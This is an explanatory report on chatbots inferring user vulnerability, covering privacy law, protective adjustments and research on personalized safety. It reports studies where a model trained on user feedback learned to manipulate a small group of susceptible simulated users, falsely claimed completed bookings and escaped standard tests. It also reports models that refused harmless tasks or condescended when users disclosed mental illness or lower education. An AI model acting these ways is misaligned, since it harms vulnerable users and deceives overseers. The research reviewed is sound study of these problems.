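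In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), some participants talked to a chatbot that called itself a friendly stranger and promised to forget the conversation. Others talked to a "companion" chatbot that promised to remember it. When the first conversation was about loneliness and relationships, people rated their comfort in opening up at 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion.

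But the two groups did not clearly behave differently. Both described themselves as very honest, and although people wrote somewhat longer answers to the stranger, the difference could be due to chance. The chatbots also differed in more than memory, since only one acted like a friend. The promise to forget was not strictly true, because the researchers recorded the conversations in both groups, though they did not read them.

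The best evidence on monitoring comes from suicide research that didn't involve chatbots. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) studied American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For 30 days, participants rated these thoughts on their phones three times a day. If they reported at least moderate thoughts of killing themselves, a researcher tried to reach them within 12 hours. The researchers had explained this procedure in detail beforehand.

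Of the 81 people who remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once. Among those who had considered hiding or understating their thoughts, most didn't want a researcher to contact them, about half feared a visit from the emergency services, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalization. None of the 78 check-ins led to a police visit or a hospital stay.

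The study had no group without monitoring, and some of these people might have hidden their thoughts anyway. A few said knowing someone would check on them made them more comfortable reporting. But of the 43 people who gave a usable answer about what would have made honest reporting easier, 23 wanted the researchers to drop measures such as check-ins, emergency visits or hospitalization. A chatbot that shows a helpline number may therefore discourage honest reporting less than one that can alert somebody, although one participant said even the helpline reminders had made them less truthful.

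Smaller studies have similar findings. Young adults who discussed an automated texting service for suicidal people worried that someone could trace their messages or report them (*Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults*) or that a person with access to their phone would read the messages (*Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*). *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes people who share a chatbot account and avoid intimate topics, delete chats or open a second account for personal questions. A teenager with a linked account might do the same, and a second account would have no parental controls.

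Surveillance can also deter people from looking things up. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites evidence that visits to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics fell immediately after news of American internet surveillance broke in June 2013. Chatbot users have more trouble knowing what to expect, because chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways (Partnership on AI, 2026). Researchers could directly test whether monitoring deters disclosure by telling some chatbot users that software looks for signs of suicide, telling others that it may also alert someone, telling a third group neither, and comparing what they disclose.

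### Designs that expose less

A company creates the least new information about a user if its chatbot assesses the user's state within one conversation and then discards the assessment. The chatbot can still answer carefully or show a helpline. However, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research showing that young people tend to reveal suicidal thoughts indirectly and over several sessions, so a system that keeps nothing from earlier conversations would miss some cases. The company could also repeat the inference later if it keeps the transcript.

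A lasting label on the account lets a system combine those hints, but it also preserves mistakes. If a classifier flags a novelist in March because of a scene about suicide, she may still get guarded answers in June. OpenAI's safety summaries are a compromise, since they carry some history forward but only for rare, serious cases. An expiry date would limit the damage from a wrong label, but it would also remove the label from some people who are still at risk.

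Companies can also keep the history but stop employees from reading it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a system for business customers in which software looks for patterns across related interactions, but OpenAI's staff cannot access the stored content. This means staff can't check the software's alerts against that content, which would catch many false alarms.

Inferring vulnerability on the user's device keeps the result from the company. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a related design, in which the user's profile stays on the device, where software adapts text from a model on the company's server. An attacker who saw only what the server saw guessed a personal attribute correctly 58.5% of the time, compared with 100% when the server had the full profile. But the attacker was right 55% of the time from the user's question alone.

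A distress detector on a phone would have the same weakness, because the company would still receive the messages unless the chatbot also ran on the phone. A detector small enough for a phone would probably make more mistakes than one on a server, and it would miss whatever the user typed on a laptop.

With self-declaration, the company knows only what users choose to tell it, such as their age or a wish for extra care. This works well only for people who want protection. In 2022, the British regulator Ofcom found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult's age on it. The people who understated their suicidal thoughts to researchers would presumably not tell a company they were at risk either.

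### European law on inferred health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing health data and some other sensitive information unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Health data include anything that reveals a person's physical or mental health. The law doesn't specify whether a company's guess counts as health data, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the law broadly.

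The leading case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, which required certain officials to declare their private interests and published parts of the declarations online. The published parts included the name of a spouse or partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2022, the court ruled that information from which people can deduce a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself.

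The court later extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. A classifier's flag for suicidal intent is therefore very likely health data, even if it is only a probability or is wrong. A prediction that someone is 15 is also personal data, but age isn't on the list of sensitive categories, so companies can more easily justify predicting it.

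Explicit consent is the most obvious basis for detecting distress, but a company can hardly ask for it during a crisis. Another exception covers protecting a person's vital interests, such as by saving a life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Someone typing coherent messages to a chatbot may not meet that condition.

These rules have already affected suicide prevention. When Facebook began scanning posts worldwide for signs of suicidal thoughts in 2017, it left out the EU. Instagram introduced a limited version in Europe in 2020 that could make harmful posts less visible, but did not refer them to human reviewers who could contact the emergency services. The company attributed the lack of referrals to data protection law.

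The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need, to use it only for purposes compatible with the original one, and to delete it when they no longer need it. A company that used a suicide flag to select advertisements would find it very hard to meet the second requirement.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

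The ban covers systems that cause this distortion, whether or not the company intended it. A chatbot that pressured children into harmful spending could break the law even if its maker had never tried to work out who was a child. The ban doesn't require companies to detect vulnerable users, though a company that doesn't try to may find it harder to prevent such harm. Using an inference about someone's vulnerability to protect them would not normally count as exploitation.

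Many of the people researchers worry about fall outside the list. A person with a lasting mental illness may count as disabled, but someone in acute distress after a breakup probably does not. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude ordinary loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can experience it. A neighboring provision, which bans harmful manipulation of anyone, could cover some of these cases. The Act's rules on emotion recognition add little protection, because they apply to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not from the meaning of text.

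### American state laws

The main federal law on medical privacy covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not chatbot companies, so much of the relevant law comes from the states. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies may offer these chatbots only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

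When a company knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires it to tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A month after the law passed, OpenAI's protections for teenagers covered sensitive topics and referrals to support, but not the three-hour reminders, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*.

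New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, goes further on detection by requiring a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. It also requires reminding users of all ages that the companion is not human.

Other state laws restrict what companies do with the information. Utah prohibits companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling users' health information or using what they type to target most advertisements. The law does not cover general-purpose chatbots. Washington's My Health My Data Act is broader. It protects health information even when a company has inferred it from other data, and it explicitly covers inferences made by machine learning. A company needs separate consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide a service the person has requested.

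### Where the duties conflict

New York requires chatbot companies to look for suicidal thoughts in their users, while Washington may require them to get consent before inferring such thoughts. Washington doesn't accept agreement to general terms of use as consent, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't requested a check for suicidal thoughts. A company could argue that safety checks are a necessary part of any chatbot service, but that argument is untested.

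SB 243 leaves more room for privacy. Companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so software has to scan the messages, but the company doesn't need to label the account. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the reports can't include personal information. A company could meet that reporting requirement by keeping only a count of referrals.

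SB 243 may discourage companies from estimating users' ages, because its additional duties for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. Another California law, AB 1043, will weaken this incentive from January 2027. Phones and computers will ask for the user's age during setup and pass an age range to apps, and the law will treat developers who receive that range as knowing it. This requires no identity document or analysis of conversations, but if a child lies about their age during setup, every app will receive the wrong range.

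European data protection law tells companies to collect little personal data, but it can also penalize them for not finding out which users are children. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it had no effective way to keep minors out. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires online platforms to protect minors but does not oblige them to process additional personal data to identify which users are minors. It's not clear that chatbots count as online platforms under that law.

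A duty to warn the police would conflict most directly with deleting data. A company that deletes its assessment of a user after each conversation could still refer suicidal users to a helpline, as SB 243 requires. It would have much more trouble recognizing someone who hints at violence over several weeks.

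## Whether models should behave differently toward vulnerable users

Flagging a user as vulnerable protects them only if the company acts on the flag. The company's response could range from changing one sentence of the chatbot's next reply to sending the police to the user's home. A response is an adjustment if the company makes it because the user has said they are vulnerable or a system has inferred it. Even when the flag is accurate, an adjustment may not help, because a model that knows more about a person may treat them worse.

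### From a gentler reply to a call to the police

The table lists the main adjustments from mild to severe.

| Adjustment | Example | Cost to a user who didn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Softer claims and more questions | Asks about past eating problems before writing a diet plan | Slower, less direct answers |
| Offer of human help | Shows a helpline number | A moment's annoyance |
| Refusal to affirm delusions | Sympathizes with a user's fear but doesn't agree that the neighbors are spying | Little, unless the neighbors really are spying |
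| Safer model | Passes the conversation to a model that handles distress better | A sudden change in tone or ability |
| Restricted topics | Withholds calorie targets or romantic role-play | Loss of legitimate information or entertainment |
| Lockout | Ends the conversation or closes the account | Loss of the service and perhaps of past chats |
| Alert to other people | Contacts a relative or the police | Exposure, fear and possibly detention |

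A single reply can adjust to a vulnerable user in several ways. In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges the user's fear, states that no aircraft can do this, suggests a breathing exercise and proposes talking to a professional or a friend. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It said in 2025 that, to respect users' privacy, it did not report them to the police for being at risk of harming themselves.

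Software can choose among adjustments automatically. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a system that builds a user profile from earlier chats and scores each new request's risk from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the system allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses it but offers an alternative, or refuses it outright.

Most of the evidence on effects concerns the milder adjustments, and there is little on whether lockouts or police visits make chatbot users safer. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey of people in crisis, nobody phoned a helpline, so offering one may help only a small share of those who see it. The users and mental health professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) wanted chatbots to explain their limits early, before any refusal. A refusal probably hurts more after someone has confided in a chatbot for an hour.

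### What OpenAI's tests measured

The best-known figures on the milder adjustments come from OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, which the company prepared with more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that did not fully follow its own guidelines for sensitive conversations.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in actual use | Fall according to clinicians | Desired replies in an automated test, before and after |
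|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians reported lower figures, but they compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated. The clinicians are still the more independent check, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to grade it automatically.

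Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered half of the replies acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so agreement of about 75% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This disagreement about what makes a good reply limits how confident anyone can be that an adjustment improves a reply.

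All of these figures measure replies, not what happened to users. A chatbot that recommends a helpline scores well even if the user never calls. To find out whether the update helped people, OpenAI would have to compare the later well-being of similar users of the old and new versions.

Newer results have the same limit. OpenAI reported that its next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on mental health than the October model. In May 2026, the company reported on safety summaries of earlier conversations, which it had developed with psychiatrists and psychologists. According to NeuronFeed, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%.

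The summaries seem to have little downside for other users. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise describes a model that handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. The model also did better on all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

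Outside OpenAI, *K-Bench* (2026) tested models on high-risk mental health conversations, using a benchmark that clinicians helped calibrate. It found that the leading models were supportive and assessed several kinds of risk consistently. Weaker models often failed to explore the risk at all, which left them no basis for adjusting to the user.

### Evidence that knowing the user helps

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for some. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer ordinary questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without seeing the profile. For highly vulnerable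 profiles, the same answers scored about 5 (safe) without the profile and 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the person to the question. For highly vulnerable people, this raised the score from 3 to almost 4, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Users might mention the relevant facts themselves. On health questions, the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention overlapped almost completely with the five that professionals considered most relevant. But people may behave differently when they actually write to a chatbot, and no human experts checked the AI model's ratings.

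*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same method to real conversations. ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated about one in five of these as high-risk. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers also gave the judge a profile drawn from the user's earlier chats. With the profile, the judge changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk, and fewer than 10% of its high-risk ratings to low-risk. Random variation in the judge's scores would have changed similar numbers of ratings in each direction, so the profile must have caused most of the difference.

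The biggest change was in conversations about fitness and lifestyle. The judge rated about a third of them high-risk without the profile and more than half with it. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights looks harmless unless the profile shows that the user has an ulcer or has recently had surgery. In the cases the researchers examined, the user had usually mentioned such facts already. ChatGPT had used them to personalize its tone and content but had not added warnings or a referral to a doctor.

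These ratings don't measure medical outcomes, and a judge that has just read a list of illnesses may overestimate the danger. Some of the conversations took place before ChatGPT could remember earlier chats, so the model could not have used the whole profile. Newer models were rated riskier, up to GPT-5.1. Longer conversations may partly explain this, because each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and longer conversations have more chances to include a bad one.

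Both studies gave the user's profile to the judge. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues tested giving it to the chatbot. They wrote 14,000 scenarios, such as a person asking whether to leave a partner they still love, and gave six models either the question alone or the question with details such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. With the details, the average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. However, one of the three qualities in that score was how well the reply fit the user's circumstances, so a model without the details could hardly have scored well.

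A chatbot can also get the details by asking. Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses the most useful questions and stops when it has enough information. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. *HelpBench* (2026) tested advice on privacy, safety and security and found one in ten replies potentially problematic or harmful, often because the model did not account for the user's context. In practice, it is hard to know when a chatbot should ask questions first and when users need a full answer immediately, and *HelpBench* leaves this open.

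Some tests of personalized safety use a questionable definition of safety. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,507 requests with users for whom it considers an answer unsafe, and counted only a refusal as safe. The 18 models tested refused 18.6% of these requests on average. But the requests include a person with depression who wants the ingredients for a margarita and a convicted arsonist who asks how to start a fire quickly. By this standard, a chatbot fails if it helps a former prisoner light a campfire or answers a sensitive question with a suitable warning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, 63.8%, but it helped with only 69.5% of such requests when they came from a healthy adult with no criminal record.

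### When models treat people worse

Telling a model about a user can make its answers worse if it associates people like that user with ignorance or danger. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question, they put a short biography of the user, such as a well-educated native speaker of English or a less educated non-native speaker. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography.

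One of the models, Claude 3 Opus, refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when given no user biography. The researchers judged 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking. In one, Claude told the user that the question seemed to be outside the experience of someone from a small village. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so its refusals kept correct answers from less educated ones, even if they might have looked like caution toward people whom a wrong answer could mislead.

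These figures come from 2024 models and caricatured biographies, so they don't describe today's chatbots. Newer studies suggest that some of the problem remains, in a different form. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and a LLaMA model refused nobody because of age, gender or nationality, though their tone varied. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that all four models it tested gave simpler explanations to students with low-income profiles. Simpler explanations may suit students who are struggling, but low income is a poor reason to assume that a student is struggling.

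How a model learns about a user also matters. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences about subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user wrote "I'm Black Male" in standard English. When the request was in African American or Singaporean English, they hardly ever refused but wrote more negative content. The researchers composed the dialect themselves, so real speakers might get different results. Still, a model may refuse more often when users state their identity, and less often when it infers their identity from their writing.

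The most relevant experiment, in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), gave models 176 harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones. Some requests had no biography, some began with a short one describing an ordinary job and hobbies, and some added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the ordinary one and 46.0% with the disclosure. More than half of the increase came from adding the biography, but the disclosure alone accounted for 14 more refusals.

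Other models changed less, and many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The disclosure also made models refuse somewhat more of the harmful tasks, which gave some protection. Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma is the cause, since a safety rule that reacts to certain words could have the same effect. But in a smaller test, disclosing a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have this effect. A user who wanted help with an ordinary task would have been more likely to get it without mentioning their condition.

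Personal details can also make a model too permissive. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how stored facts about a user can make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about lethal doses because the user once said she was a nurse, even though she could be suicidal.

### Models that learn to exploit susceptible users

A model might also learn to treat susceptible users worse because training rewards it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on conversations with simulated users. Another AI model rated the replies as a user might, and training made well-rated replies more likely. The researchers repeated this cycle several times.

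In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to use the users' background descriptions to distinguish the two groups. It encouraged the second group to give in and kept giving the others appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. It also happened when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

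The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding conversations meant to teach safe behavior had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but sometimes had odd effects. When the chatbot's booking tool had failed, for example, the model stopped falsely claiming to have made the booking and instead tried to talk users out of their trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the model that exploited 2% of users, because it behaved well with everyone else.

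No real people took part, and companies today use larger models and more elaborate training. But this can matter even when the raters are ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a larger share of thumbs up to conversations that could distort their beliefs. A model that can recognize susceptible users can protect or exploit them, depending on what its training rewards. A company that adjusts its model for vulnerable users therefore has to test how the model treats those users specifically, since the problem would not show up in an average over all users.

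### One careful standard for everyone

One response to these findings is to give every user replies that would be safe for a vulnerable person. The company then wouldn't need to label users as vulnerable, so it would avoid mislabeling them and creating new sensitive information about them. Ordinary users would also benefit, since they often follow wrong answers too.

OpenAI takes this approach to some risks. Its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behavior, tells them to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress. The company also says its models should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them. Anthropic's constitution, which it uses to train Claude, suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would be best overall. People who send the same message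 would then get the same answer, but how cautious that answer is would depend on who was likely to be asking.

A uniform standard works badly when good advice for one person harms another. A rule strict enough to protect a woman with anorexia would also deny a diet plan to a man whose doctor has told him to lose weight. Hedging advice for everyone can lead people to reject correct advice.

Defenders can reply that a chatbot could serve both people by giving the plan with a clear statement of who should not follow it, or by first asking everyone whether they have had an eating disorder. These measures help people who will answer honestly or act on a warning, but they do little for someone who wants the calorie target because she is ill.

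### Adjustment by inference

The first argument for inferring vulnerability is that some users won't disclose it. A man with the delusion that his neighbors are watching him doesn't think he is deluded, and a 13-year-old who wants the adult version won't admit to being 13, so neither will get protection that users have to ask for. For similar reasons, In and colleagues argue that safety standards should depend on the user. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, and GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits to users whom OpenAI's system predicts to be under 18.

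Ignoring what a user has said can also do harm. A doctor who forgot a patient's ulcer and recommended fasting would be negligent, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's findings suggest that ChatGPT often does something similar. But remembering the ulcer takes far less guesswork than inferring depression from late-night use. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly adjust if there are indications that a user is a minor, but should not make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive information.

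Critics can point out that when a condition is rare, most of the users a system flags may not have it, and that the models in Yildirim's experiment became less useful to people who mentioned their mental health. Inferring who is vulnerable also reduces users' privacy, even for those the system never flags.

Supporters could limit the damage by having a model that infers vulnerability add a question, a warning or an offer of help to its reply, without removing information. They could also require companies to send a model the same request with and without signs of vulnerability and publish any difference in refusals and accuracy. Such a test would have exposed the extra refusals in Yildirim's experiment. It would be less likely to expose the behavior that Williams and colleagues produced, unless the testers happened to include the kind of user who triggers it. Only adding to replies would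 also rule out some of the protections that teenagers may need most, such as a block on romantic role-play.

### Adjustment by the user's choice

A third position is that users should decide. Adults usually know their own history better than a classifier does, and someone who asks for extra care hasn't been wrongly flagged. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who favor safety checks based on a user's profile, suggest letting users control that profile as one way to prevent surveillance. Under Anthropic's constitution, users can also ask for less caution by telling Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk.

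The experiments on disclosure suggest that users should choose the specific protection they want rather than label themselves vulnerable. A woman recovering from anorexia could tell a chatbot never to give her calorie targets, without saying why. The chatbot could follow that instruction and would have less basis for treating her as fragile when she asked for help with her taxes.

Many people who need protection may not choose it, or may turn it off when they most need it. Letting people choose in advance partly solves this. While he is well, a man with bipolar disorder could ask a chatbot to question any large purchase he discusses after midnight. If cancelling that request took a few days, he couldn't undo it on impulse. Gambling sites similarly let customers exclude themselves for a fixed period. But this doesn't help someone having a first episode of mania, who had no reason to plan for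 one. Protection for children also can't be left to their choice, because it exists partly to restrict what they would choose.

### A rule for deciding when to adjust

These positions are compatible if each applies to different adjustments. A simple calculation helps to sort them. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is really vulnerable, b the average benefit of the adjustment to a vulnerable user, and c its average cost to anyone else. The expected benefit is p × b and the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. The adjustment is worth making when the first is larger, which is the same as:

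p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a detector flags someone for suicidal planning, and 12% of its flags are correct, as in the earlier example. For every true case there are about 7.4 false alarms, so the benefit to a suicidal user must exceed about 7.4 times the cost to anyone else. (Using exactly 12% gives 7.3, but the unrounded figure is 11.9%.)

A company can use the same rule to decide whether to adjust its replies to everyone, without a detector. In that case, p is the share of users who are vulnerable. With 0.15% of users showing signs of suicidal planning, the benefit to each of them would have to be about 670 times the harm to each of the other users. An adjustment can meet that standard if it does almost no harm to other users. Declining to affirm delusions probably qualifies, which is a good reason to do it for everyone, but withholding all information about medicines does not.

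A single flag can justify one adjustment but not another. The table uses invented units, where 1 is the annoyance of seeing a helpline banner for no reason.

| Adjustment | Benefit to a suicidal user (b) | Cost to anyone else (c) | Probability needed | Worth making at 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 50 | 1 | 2% | Yes |
| Police visit | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% | No |

The banner passes even though few people will call the helpline. If one suicidal user in 100 calls and gains 5,000 units, the average benefit per suicidal user is 50. A police visit would help the average suicidal user far more, but it fails because needless visits do so much harm. Officers may frighten the user, reveal private conversations to the family or take the person to a hospital against their will. For every 100 people flagged, 12 would gain a total of 36,000 units and 88 would lose a total of 88,000.

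Better evidence can change whether a police visit is justified. In the earlier example, human review raised the share of correct flags to about 55%, which would justify a visit, with an average gain of about 1,200 units. But this result depends on the assumed benefit to a suicidal person, which is hard to estimate because a visit can also harm them. If the average benefit were only 500 units, 67% of flags would have to be correct to justify a visit, so it would not be justified even after review. If visits did suicidal people more harm than good on average, no share of correct flags would justify them.

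The rule also assumes that a large gain for one person can make up for small losses to many others. Someone who thinks it is wrong to send the police to an innocent person's home, whatever the benefit to others, will reject that assumption when an adjustment is that severe. The assumption is also harder to defend if the false alarms repeatedly affect the same group, such as speakers of a dialect that the detector misreads.

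Finally, the calculation covers only people whom the system flags, but a severe adjustment can also change how everyone else behaves. Knorr and Ammerman's study suggests that people who fear a visit from the emergency services may hide their suicidal thoughts. A company should include the loss to these users in the calculation. In the invented units, the average gain of 1,200 from a police visit after review would disappear if each visit led 24 other suicidal users to hide their thoughts and so miss a helpline banner worth 50 to each of them.
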